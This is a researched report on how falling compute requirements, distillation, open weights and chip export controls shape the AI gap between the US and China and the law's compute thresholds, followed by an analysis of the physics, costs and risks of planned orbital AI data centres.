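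Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of rising compute efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that every developer gets better performance from the same budget. The richest developers benefit too, so they are usually the first to reach new capabilities.

Suppose that a new capability takes 10²⁶ operations and that better methods divide the number required by six each year. A large company that can run 10²⁶ operations has the capability at once. A smaller company that can run 10²⁵ gets it after about 15 months, and a university group that can run 10²³ gets it after nearly four years. By then, the large company's 10²⁶ operations achieve as much as 10²⁹ would have at the start.

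The same reasoning gives a rough formula for the delay that a chip control causes. If the leader has R times as much compute as its rival, and both budgets stay constant:

delay in years = ln R ÷ ln 6

A tenfold compute disadvantage puts the rival about 15 months behind. Halving its compute from there adds less than five months, so even a very strict control produces a limited delay. If both developers also quadruple their compute every year, a tenfold disadvantage puts the rival only about nine months behind. But the rival stays that far behind for as long as the ratio between their compute does not change.

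Whether that interval matters depends on the use. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so leaders have had almost no room to improve and others have caught up. The interval matters more in a contest such as financial trading, where a slightly better model can win most of the money.

The model also assumes that everyone learns the new methods, which has become less true. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and training data in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. A developer that has to rediscover its rivals' methods falls further behind than you would expect from its chips alone.

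### How fast the requirement falls

The sixfold rate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then examined three families of Meta's Llama models. The models within each family share their methods and data, so the differences between them show how much extra compute raises the score. The researchers attributed the rest of the improvement over time to better algorithms:

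capability = k × ln(operations) + b

The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The number of operations needed for a fixed capability therefore fell about sixfold each year (e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168)).

At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take a fiftieth as many, 2 × 10²⁴, in about 2.2 years (ln 50 ÷ ln 6). A cluster just under the limit in the US rule on rented chips could perform that many operations in about 90 days. So by early 2029 a Chinese company could in principle reproduce a 10²⁶-operation model from late 2026 using chips rented without a licence.

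The estimate is very uncertain. Depending on the Llama family and the statistical error, the annual gain could be anywhere from nothing to fiftyfold.

| Annual gain | Basis | Time for a fiftyfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | Llama 2 family | 2.8 years |
| 6× | Average of the three families | 2.2 years |
| 9× | Models with the best algorithms, rather than the highest capability | 1.8 years |
| 20× | Llama 3.1 family | 1.3 years |

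Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure, which is far above earlier estimates. They also assume that algorithms improve equally at every scale, because they lacked the data to test this. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that this assumption may be wrong because many innovations help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a design that activates only part of the network for each word saves 10% at 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. If real improvements follow this pattern, developers with small clusters gain less than the average rate implies, and chip controls delay them for longer.

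The calculation also covers only the final training run. It leaves out earlier experiments, the cost of collecting data and the chips needed to serve users afterwards.

DeepSeek's V3 gives a rough check. A common approximation is that training takes six operations for each active parameter and each word or part of a word in the training data. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion such pieces of text, which gives:

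6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek's V3, released 21 months later, needed at most a third as many. V3 was also the better model, so matching GPT-4's performance would have taken even fewer.

### Distillation

Other routes, such as distillation, spread capability faster than better algorithms do. In distillation, a developer trains a student model to imitate the answers of a stronger teacher model. This takes little compute because the teacher's developer has already worked out how to produce good answers. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate, so any saving from distillation comes on top of the sixfold rate.

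In January 2025, DeepSeek compared two ways of training an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters. It trained one copy by trial and error on problems with answers a computer could check, and another on about 800,000 examples, produced largely by its own much bigger R1 model. The first copy solved 47% of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition, and the second solved 73%.

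A company can distil a teacher model without access to its weights by using an account that lets it ask many questions, though the developer's terms usually forbid this. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Developers can close such accounts or hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, but it can be hard to distinguish a customer who is copying a model from one who is using it heavily.

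Distillation works best for catching up. A student model rarely surpasses its teacher across the board, and outsiders cannot query a model that its developer has not released. If American developers kept their best models private for longer, Chinese companies would have to wait longer to imitate them.

### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them gets the result of the whole training run. Running the model takes far fewer chips than training it. V3's weights take up about 671 gigabytes, and eight of NVIDIA's H20 chips together have 768 gigabytes of memory. A single server with eight H20s, which NVIDIA could lawfully sell in China until April 2025, can therefore run a model that took 2,048 chips to train.

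As Ansari points out, nobody can recall or repair copies of a model once users have them, and users can remove any information showing where the model came from. They can also adapt it to a new purpose, typically using less than 1% of the original training compute.

Meta led open-weight publishing in 2023, but Chinese companies now release the strongest open-weight models. American chip controls were designed to keep capability from reaching China. They do little about a model that a Chinese company gives away, which developers in Iran or Russia can download as easily as those in France.

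### Training over many sites

Chips in an ordinary training cluster exchange updates every few seconds. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for much longer before the sites combine their changes. In 2024, volunteers and companies trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, across three continents, and the sites combined their changes only once every 38 minutes. If each parameter's change takes one byte, a site has to send about 10 gigabytes each time, an average of 35 megabits a second, which a good home internet connection can handle.

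Distributed training lets a developer combine chips that are already scattered around the world, though it does not reduce the number needed. It can also hide the size of a project. Ansari cites a calculation that a developer could have split the training of BLOOM, a public research model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, into 58 jobs of 10²² each at different cloud companies. Each company would have seen only a modest customer, and a regulator would struggle to connect the jobs unless the companies shared their records.

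The method is still far from the frontier. INTELLECT-1 was trained on about a trillion tokens, which took roughly 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶. Larger models require sending more data between sites and more memory at each site. Ansari thinks large training runs could become physically hard to detect within a decade if the method keeps scaling up.

### How far behind Chinese models are

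The published gap between Chinese and US models depends heavily on the measure. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put Chinese models 6% behind in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Two Chinese models appeared that month in the ranking by LiveBench, which tests models on a range of tasks. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had also reached the top of a ranking for agentic coding, in which models program with little supervision. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state-owned newspaper China Daily, reported a gap of about 3%, which may not be comparable with Bloomberg's figure.

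The gap looks larger when measured in time. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests in the same way as the study by Ho and colleagues. In October 2025 it had used the same index to put the average lag of open-weight models from any country at about three months. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, so the two lags are now largely the same. In late November 2026 *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months and linked it to export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

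A small difference in test scores can represent many months of work. When the best models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, weaker models catch up on that test even if they are no closer on harder problems. Developers can also train models for well-known tests. The lag in months is a better guide to what a chip control achieves, though, like the difference in scores, it covers only models that the public can use.

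American companies have stronger models that they have not released. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 in November on the company's own version of the Capabilities Index, while its strongest released model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. Anthropic's released models had gained 4.7 points between June and August, and at that rate the gap equals roughly three months of progress. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but nobody has published comparable scores for them.

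### Did the controls cause the lag?

Chinese developers have often said that they lack computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The technical report for DeepSeek's V3.2 model, from December 2025, attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to less training compute. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less. He said that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research.

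These statements are good evidence, although a company that is behind has a reason to blame its equipment. DeepSeek's engineering choices support them. To make up for the slow links between the H800s that trained V3, DeepSeek set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, about 15%, to manage communication. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei chips, failed, and gone back to NVIDIA's for training. The resulting delay was partly due to the Chinese government, since officials had encouraged the company to use Huawei's chips.

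National compute totals are also consistent with the delay formula. The United States has received about seven times as much new AI compute as China since 2022. If the leading developers' budgets differed by the same ratio, the formula would give a delay of about 13 months if both sides' compute stayed constant, or between seven and eight months if it quadrupled every year. Epoch AI's average of seven months is close to the lower figure. But national totals are a poor proxy for individual companies' budgets, and American companies would probably have bought more chips than Chinese ones even without export controls.

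The best evidence on the other side is that the gap in scores between Chinese and American models narrowed in the fourth year of the controls. Bloomberg's analysts think Chinese companies are following a leaner approach that may sacrifice some performance, while American companies use plentiful NVIDIA chips to maximize it. Critics of the controls argue that the chip shortage made Chinese engineers more efficient, which is probably true to some extent. But DeepSeek published its methods, and an American company that adopts them can apply them to many more chips.

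The narrowing also does not show that chips are unimportant, because Chinese developers kept getting them. They bought H800s and H20s legally, rented NVIDIA chips abroad and acquired smuggled ones. They could also imitate American models through distillation. A fair test would compare today's Chinese models with the ones the same companies would have built if they could have bought chips without restriction, but nobody can observe those.

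The controls have probably delayed the best Chinese models by months rather than years. They likely have a larger effect on how many people those models can serve and how many experiments their developers can run.

### What falling requirements do to legal thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶. Lawmakers chose these numbers as a proxy for capability, but as algorithms improve, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that first took 10²⁶ operations will take less than the EU's threshold after about 15 months. DeepSeek's V3 was already below that threshold in 2024.

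On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any single run, even if it put no limit on the speed of its research.

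*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the web forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that would rely on checking compute. But the disclosure said "most", not all, and forum member Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, might still be above the threshold, using 3 × 10²⁶ operations as a guess for Fable 5. Under SB 53, training even one model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, but the duty to publish a report on each new frontier model doesn't cover the company's smaller models.

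Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the same day that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss capable models. He said an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had escaped regulation for this reason. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOPs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Competitors keep their figures secret, so outsiders cannot check the comparison.

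Other researchers want the opposite. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ because training budgets have grown so fast. A fixed threshold covers more ordinary models as budgets grow and misses more of the powerful ones as algorithms improve, so adjusting the number can't solve both problems at once. The EU can update its threshold, but the Act has no formula for doing so automatically.

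Distillation also creates a loophole in training-compute thresholds. A developer could train a teacher model above the threshold, never release it, and sell a student model that falls below. These thresholds also leave out the compute a model uses to answer. A model can solve harder problems when it works for an hour than when it answers at once, with no change in its training compute.

Some alternatives measure the model more directly. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan replied that this ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on the capability index (137 against 149). Faisal (2026) points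 out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan would instead track a model's capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, with outside evaluators working inside the companies.

Developers can estimate how much compute they will use to train a model before they start, so regulators can still use a compute threshold to decide which models to examine first. But regulators need another way to find dangerous models below the threshold.

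### What total compute still decides

A single training run uses a small part of a leading developer's compute. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would take about 70 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations, the California threshold. At $2 an hour, that run would cost $140 million. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That run would have cost less than 2% of this amount.

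Much of the rest goes to running models. Each copy occupies chips while it works, so a company with a tenth as many chips can run about a tenth as many copies of the same model. It has to serve fewer customers or give each of them less computing time. Better algorithms reduce the computing each copy needs, but they do so for every company that has them, so the company with more chips can still run more copies.

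The remainder goes largely to research, including experiments and the production of artificial training data. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how research depends on chips:

rate of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

A laboratory with the same researchers and a tenth of the compute would progress at about 35% of its original speed. If AI systems did all the work, labour would depend on chips too, so cutting compute to a tenth would cut progress to a tenth. These figures rest on a forecaster's estimates of how much labour and compute each contribute to progress, not on measurements, and a slower laboratory can still copy what faster ones discover. But the estimates suggest that a shortage of chips will matter more as AI does more of the research.

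Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favours regulating research compute, which a threshold for single training runs does not cover. Regulators would need to know how companies divide their chips between research and serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing this division, along with the share of research that AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents.

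Limiting total compute protects against some dangers more than others. A government that wants to run millions of AI workers, or search all its rivals' software for flaws, needs many chips, so a shortage limits it even if it has an excellent model. Someone trying to design a pathogen may need only one copy of a model. AlphaFold, an early protein-prediction system, took only about 10²⁰ operations to train, a millionth of the California threshold. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers use their head start to build defences, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a much better model may not find a cure for a pathogen made with the help of a weaker one.

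## What is planned in orbit and whether it can work

Several companies plan to build orbital data centres, which are satellites that carry AI chips and run them on solar power, to avoid the long wait for grid power on Earth. American companies have asked their government for permission to launch more than a million of these satellites, but only a few small ones are in orbit now.

### From test satellites to a million

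Satellites have for some time used AI for minor jobs, such as detecting clouds in their own images, analysing their telemetry and planning tasks, according to *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026). Data-centre chips in orbit are more recent. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched Starcloud-1, a 60-kilogram test satellite carrying one NVIDIA H100. The satellite trained a very small language model in orbit and ran a version of Gemma, an open-weight model from Google.

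China started earlier and on a larger scale. Its Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 working satellites and has run Alibaba's Qwen3 model, according to *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a cost study by Forethought, a research group on the effects of advanced AI. *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from NSDPI, a policy institute at the University of Virginia, describes the constellation as part of a broader military and intelligence strategy.

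The larger projects are still plans. The Secure World Foundation, which promotes the sustainable use of space, listed nine in May 2026. The table takes the sizes and orbits from that list, published with the analysis in *To ODC or not to ODC* (Shi and Christensen, 2026).

| Project | Planned satellites | Planned altitude | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, Starmind (US) | 1,000,000 | 500–2,000 km | Approved 25 November 2026; production planned from late 2027 |
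| Starcloud (US) | 88,000 | 600–850 km | One test satellite launched; application not yet approved |
| Blue Origin, Project Sunrise (US) | 51,600 | 500–1,800 km | Application not yet approved |
| Cowboy Space, Stampede (US) | 20,000 | 700–1,000 km | Application not yet approved |
| ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab, Three-Body (China) | 2,800 | 500–1,000 km | 12 satellites in orbit |
| Google and Planet, Project Suncatcher (US) | 81 in the reference design | about 650 km | Two prototypes due in early 2027 |
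| Beijing Orbital Twilight Technology (China) | 16 | 700–800 km | Announced |
| TakeMe2Space (India) | 6 | Low orbit | Announced |
| Space Compass (Japan) | 3 or more | Geostationary | Announced |

The largest numbers in company filings are upper limits. An analyst quoted by S&P Global warned of a significant gap between what companies file for and what they launch. SpaceX told investors before it went public in 2026 that orbital data centres involve "significant technical complexity and unproven technologies".

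SpaceX applied on 30 January 2026 to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses satellites' use of radio, for approval of orbital data centres. According to the FCC's summary of the application, *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), the satellites would communicate mainly by laser, with one another and with Starlink, SpaceX's existing internet constellation. The FCC approved up to a million of them on 25 November, with deadlines running to 2040. No other American company on the list had approval by then, according to Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) reports that the approved orbits are between 500 and 1,002 kilometres up.

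SpaceX showed the design of its first satellite model, AI1, in June 2026 (Quartz, 2026). SpaceX's *Starmind* page lists a span of 70 metres, a height of 20 metres, and computing power of 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak. That is about as much power as one rack of 72 NVIDIA chips uses on the ground. The satellites will use NVIDIA's Rubin chips, according to Techstrong IT's *SpaceX and NVIDIA Team Up for Starmind Orbital AI*. Basenor's *SpaceX Starmind AI Satellite*, a vendor's blog post, reports that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, has since raised the peak to 250 kilowatts, so the design may still be changing.

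Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) calculates that a million AI1s would supply 120 gigawatts. SpaceX says it aims to add 100 gigawatts a year. Forethought cites forecasts that companies will build about 100 gigawatts of data centres on the ground by 2030.

Google's Project Suncatcher is a research programme. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes its design of 81 satellites, which carry Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and fly within a kilometre of a central one. The design uses many satellites instead of one large station because people or robots would have to assemble a station in space. Starcloud, by contrast, eventually wants to build stations by docking modules of about 40 megawatts to a central spine. Google will next launch the pair of prototypes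 with the satellite-imaging company Planet, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Google's Project Suncatcher*.

### Sunlight

A satellite 550 kilometres up circles the Earth about every 95 minutes and can spend 36 minutes of each orbit in shadow, so it needs batteries and extra solar panels to charge them. Most of the planned data centres would avoid this by using a dawn-dusk orbit, which passes near both poles and follows the line between day and night. The pull of the Earth's equatorial bulge turns the plane of this orbit once a year, which keeps it facing the Sun.

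A solar panel in orbit can produce up to eight times as much energy as one on Earth, according to Google Research's *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*. Forethought estimates three to five times. The estimates differ largely because Google compares orbit with a site at middle latitudes, while Forethought compares it with a good site for solar power.

Sunlight above the atmosphere carries 1,361 watts per square metre, of which a panel might turn 300 into electricity. The panels for one gigawatt would then cover:

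1,000,000,000 W ÷ 300 W/m² ≈ 3.3 million m², or 3.3 km²

The true area would be larger, because panels age and the satellite's other equipment also needs power. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, allows for such losses, and its estimate is equivalent to 5.6 km² for a gigawatt. That is about 680 square metres for each of the 8,300 AI1s needed to reach a gigawatt.

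### Heat

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat. A vacuum insulates well, so a satellite can't cool its chips with air or evaporating water and has to radiate the heat away as infrared light. A flat radiator that faces empty space on both sides sheds:

heat per square metre = 2 × ε × σ × T⁴

Here ε is the emissivity, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well a surface radiates, σ is a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At an emissivity of 0.9 and a temperature of 300 K (27°C), the result is about 830 watts per square metre, so radiating one gigawatt of heat requires 1.2 km² of radiator.

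Radiators also absorb heat from the Sun and the Earth. If the absorbed heat equals a fifth of what the radiator emits, the area has to grow by a quarter. Turyshev's base case comes to 2.5 km² per gigawatt. Hotter radiators can be much smaller because the heat they emit rises with the fourth power of temperature, and at 350 K the ideal area falls to 0.65 km². However, AI chips automatically slow down at around 83–85°C, and the coolant has to be well below that to cool them. Forethought puts the practical limit at 40–60°C, or 313–333 K.

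Even the larger area is less than half that of the solar panels, so the main difficulty is weight. The radiators on the International Space Station shed about 13 watts per kilogram, so a gigawatt would need 77,000 tonnes of them. Forethought thinks carbon-fibre panels could reach 175 watts per kilogram, which would cut the mass to 5,700 tonnes. It also expects cooling to cost less than on Earth. NASA's ground tests of similar materials suggest about 90 watts per kilogram, and nobody has flown such radiators at this scale. Turyshev adds that small meteoroids will puncture large radiators, so engineers have to divide them into sections that can be shut off separately, which adds valves and weight.

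### Radiation

Charged particles slowly degrade a chip, and a single particle can also change a bit in its memory or calculations. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested both effects by running a TPU in a proton beam. They expect a chip behind 10 millimetres of aluminium to absorb about 750 rad, a unit of radiation dose, in five years. The chip's memory first showed irregularities at 2,000 rad, and no part of the chip failed permanently at doses up to 15,000 rad.

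That margin depends on the thickness of the shield. Turyshev gives a dose of about 5,000 rad for a similar orbit behind only a few millimetres of aluminium, which is above the level where the memory became unreliable. Ten millimetres of aluminium weighs 27 kilograms per square metre, so engineers can shield the chips but not much else.

Bit flips caused by radiation are harder to prevent. In beam tests, Google's TPU made an undetected error about once per 17 rad of radiation, or nine times a year at the expected dose in orbit. A chip answering one request a second would get about one in three million wrong, which is tolerable for most purposes. A training run on 10,000 chips would have an undetected error roughly every six minutes. Google's researchers say the effect on training needs more study.

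The test also produced memory errors too large for the chip to correct, at a rate equivalent to about three a year in orbit. Forethought assumes 0.01 to 0.1 a year for a GPU, which looks too optimistic. A satellite that answers separate requests can reload the model and continue, but a training run may have to go back to its last saved copy.

### Links between satellites

When thousands of chips train one model, they have to combine their changes to it after every step. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) compares 8,000 racks in a building with 8,000 satellites of one rack each, arranged in a cube and joined by lasers as fast as Starlink's. In the building, 28,800 terabytes a second can pass from one half of the network to the other, compared with 10 terabytes a second in the cube.

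For a model with a trillion parameters, van Berkel estimates that the chips do 500,000 operations for each byte that has to cross. The links therefore limit the cube to:

10¹³ bytes a second × 500,000 = 5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

The racks in the building would do about 2 × 10²¹, 400 times as many. Based on this evidence, van Berkel does not find it credible that anyone will train leading models in orbit at a competitive cost within two or three years, and calls even ten years optimistic.

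Links of 10 terabits a second, a hundred times Starlink's rate, would cut van Berkel's factor of 400 to four. Google is aiming for about that rate on each link and has sent 0.8 terabits a second each way in a laboratory. It wants its satellites only 100–200 metres from their neighbours because a laser beam spreads as it travels, so a nearby receiver collects much more light and can take in more data.

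The estimate also assumes that the chips combine their changes after every million tokens, the words or parts of words in the training data. Meta used up to 16 million for its largest Llama 3 model, which cuts the traffic per operation to a sixteenth. Together with Google's links, that would remove the bottleneck in theory, though delays across the network would remain. Methods like the one behind INTELLECT-1 need even less traffic, but developers have used them only for much smaller models.

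So the network does not permanently rule out training in orbit. But operators would have to keep thousands of satellites in formation while each aimed several lasers at its neighbours, and Google's published design covers only 81 satellites.

### Links to the ground

Inference needs little communication between satellites if each one can hold a whole model, but questions and answers have to travel between the satellite and the ground. The distance adds only a few milliseconds, or somewhat longer for places far from the satellite's path.

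Turyshev models a direct laser link with a peak of 200 gigabits a second. A ground station is in view only a fifth of the time, and clouds and other losses reduce the average to about 26 gigabits a second. For a 100-kilowatt satellite, the link could carry 148 gigabytes for every kilowatt-hour of computing. If a written answer is 6 kilobytes and uses 0.3 watt-hours, a kilowatt-hour of answers comes to only 20 megabytes, so a thousand satellites could share the link without filling it. The limit matters more for jobs that constantly query a large database on the ground.

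AI1 would avoid the problem of clouds by sending its results by laser to Starlink satellites, which pass them to the ground by radio.

### Repair and replacement

On Earth, technicians replace broken chips within hours or days. Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 H100s. Using Meta's figures, Forethought assumes that an orbital data centre would lose 9% of its chips a year:

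0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62

After five years 38% of the chips would have failed, and the panels and radiators that served them would be partly wasted. Each unit of computing delivered over the five years would cost about 25% more, by Turyshev's formula for such losses. The actual failure rate could be lower, since space has no dust or humidity, or higher, since the chips would be exposed to radiation and must first survive a launch.

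Operators design low-orbit satellites to last about five years. Data-centre owners on the ground replace their chips about as often, but keep the building, the cooling plant and the grid connection for perhaps 20 years. When a satellite is retired, its power and cooling equipment burns up along with its chips. An operator with one gigawatt of AI1 satellites would have to launch about 1,700 replacements a year to maintain that capacity.

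### The weight of one gigawatt

Musk's public estimate is 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne, or 100 watts per kilogram. At that rate, one gigawatt of computing would weigh 10,000 tonnes. Other assumptions give much higher weights. The table shows what it would cost to launch them at $1,500 a kilogram, Forethought's estimate of the present launch cost, and at $200 a kilogram, which Google and others treat as a target.

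| Basis | Mass for 1 GW | Launch at $1,500/kg | Launch at $200/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's estimate, 100 W/kg | 10,000 tonnes | $15 billion | $2 billion |
| SpaceX's specification for AI1, 70 W/kg | 14,300 tonnes | $21 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Turyshev, low | 34,000 tonnes | $51 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Turyshev, high | 59,000 tonnes | $89 billion | $11.8 billion |

Forethought's slower scenario for the growth of orbital computing supports the heavier estimates. In it, 1,095 launches of 150 tonnes carry a total of 4 gigawatts, or about 41,000 tonnes per gigawatt. SpaceX's specification implies that an AI1 weighs about two tonnes, roughly as much as one of NVIDIA's largest ground systems, which has no solar panels or radiators for use in orbit. A current Starlink satellite weighs about 20 kilograms for each kilowatt its panels produce, compared with 14 for AI1. SpaceX may reach this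 lower weight by stripping down the racks and using lighter panels, but it has not yet flown an AI1.

The price of a launch depends mostly on Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket. By early 2026 it had flown 11 times, and SpaceX had reused a booster but not the upper stage that reaches orbit. Forethought estimates that launches would cost about $228 a kilogram if SpaceX reused only boosters, $93 if it flew both stages ten times and $51 if it flew them 25 times. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues instead extrapolate from SpaceX's past prices, which have fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total mass it has launched. If that continued, the price would fall below $200 a kilogram around 2035, after some 1,800 Starship flights. Current US approvals for Starship's launch sites allow 145 flights a year.

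### Costs in orbit and on Earth

Putting data centres in orbit saves less on electricity than the companies' publicity suggests. By van Berkel's figures, a one-gigawatt data centre on Earth costs $35–60 billion to build and uses about $0.6 billion of energy a year, or $3 billion over a satellite's lifetime. Even with the lightest satellites in the table, launch at today's price costs five times as much as that lifetime energy. At $200 a kilogram, launch costs less than the energy, but the satellites themselves are an additional cost.

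Computing in orbit also avoids the cost of buildings, cooling plant and electrical equipment, which van Berkel puts at $26–40 billion. That is probably too high, because most of the cost of a data centre is computing hardware, which is needed in orbit too. Forethought counts $25.6 billion for computing hardware out of a total of about $37–43 billion, and the Carnegie study of data-centre sites put computing equipment at about 80% of the capital cost.

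Forethought compared three ways to build on Earth with three cases in orbit, all for one gigawatt over five years.

| Scenario | Cost |
|---|---|
| Earth, grid power | $37.6 billion |
| Earth, off-grid solar and gas | $36.8 billion |
| Earth, off-grid solar and batteries | $42.5 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250/kg | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100/kg, hardware 17% lighter than on Earth | $35.0 billion |
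| Orbit, launch at $50/kg, hardware 54% lighter | $30.3 billion |

Computing in orbit becomes competitive with computing on Earth at a launch price of around $100 a kilogram. In the most favourable case, it is 18% cheaper than the cheapest option on Earth.

Turyshev is more sceptical. On Earth, everything except the chips and servers costs $10,000–40,000 per kilowatt. To match that, an orbital data centre weighing 40 kilograms per kilowatt could cost only $250–1,000 a kilogram to build and launch. Launching it at $200 a kilogram would leave $50–800 for construction. Even if a 575-kilogram Starlink satellite cost as little as $1 million to build, that would be about $1,700 a kilogram. Even with cheap launches, then, satellites would have to become much cheaper to build. At the weight SpaceX claims for AI1, the limit for building and launching rises to $700–2,800 a kilogram, and orbit looks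 far more plausible.

The studies therefore differ mainly on how light and cheap the satellites can be, and SpaceX has the best information on both. SpaceX's plan also depends on speed. The Carnegie estimate, scaled up to a gigawatt, implies that a one-year delay costs over $5 billion. A company stuck in a long queue for grid power might pay a premium of that size for orbit if the satellites and rockets were ready.

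Musk predicted that orbit would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two or three years. Forethought thinks three to five years is possible if Starship's development stays on schedule, but does not expect orbit to supply a meaningful share of the world's compute before 2030. It considers a large share, even a majority of new capacity, credible later in the 2030s. That later forecast depends on a rocket, a radiator and a satellite factory that are still unproven.

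### Which work suits orbit first

The easiest case is processing data collected in space. An imaging satellite that finds ships in its own pictures can send down a list of their positions instead of the pictures, and an operator may pay well to get the list sooner. Turyshev considers this credible now, along with small amounts of computing on communications satellites, which already have the power, pointing equipment and ground links that a separate data centre would have to pay for.

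Inference for customers on Earth comes next. Each request can run on a single satellite, little data has to travel between the satellite and the ground, and losing one satellite barely affects the service. Jobs that can wait, such as producing training data overnight, would suit orbit better than a service that must never fail. Orbital computing could have a very large market even if it were limited to inference.

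Training a leading model is the workload least suited to orbit. It would send little to the ground once the data were in place, but it needs dense satellite formations and fast links that nobody has yet flown. Military users might start before orbital computing is cheap. NSDPI argues that the United States should judge it partly by its resilience in a conflict, even while it costs more than computing on the ground.

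### Collisions, re-entry and astronomy

About 15,000 working satellites were in orbit in May 2026, so a million more would multiply the number by nearly 70. Starlink has so far had no confirmed loss to debris in about 27,000 satellite-years, and its satellites steer around possible collisions about 300,000 times a year. But AI1 would be a much bigger target, and dawn-dusk orbits lie in one of the regions with the most debris. Each collision creates fragments that can cause further collisions.

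Shi and Christensen point out that safety standards written for single satellites don't work for a million of them. If 99% leave orbit properly at the end of their lives, 10,000 would remain as debris. A collision risk of one in a thousand per satellite would mean about 1,000 collisions.

Satellites that leave orbit burn up and release aluminium oxide. Van Berkel reports that US government scientists simulated 10,000 tonnes of re-entering satellites a year and found temperature changes of about 1.5 degrees in the upper atmosphere. Replacing a million two-tonne satellites every five years would mean 400,000 tonnes re-entering a year. Their chips and metals could not be recycled, a problem discussed in Ars Technica's *SpaceX's orbital data centers would create a new category of e-waste* (2026). SpaceX has said it will start with a smaller deployment and take part in studies of the atmospheric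 effects, and its application mentions reusing satellites in space.

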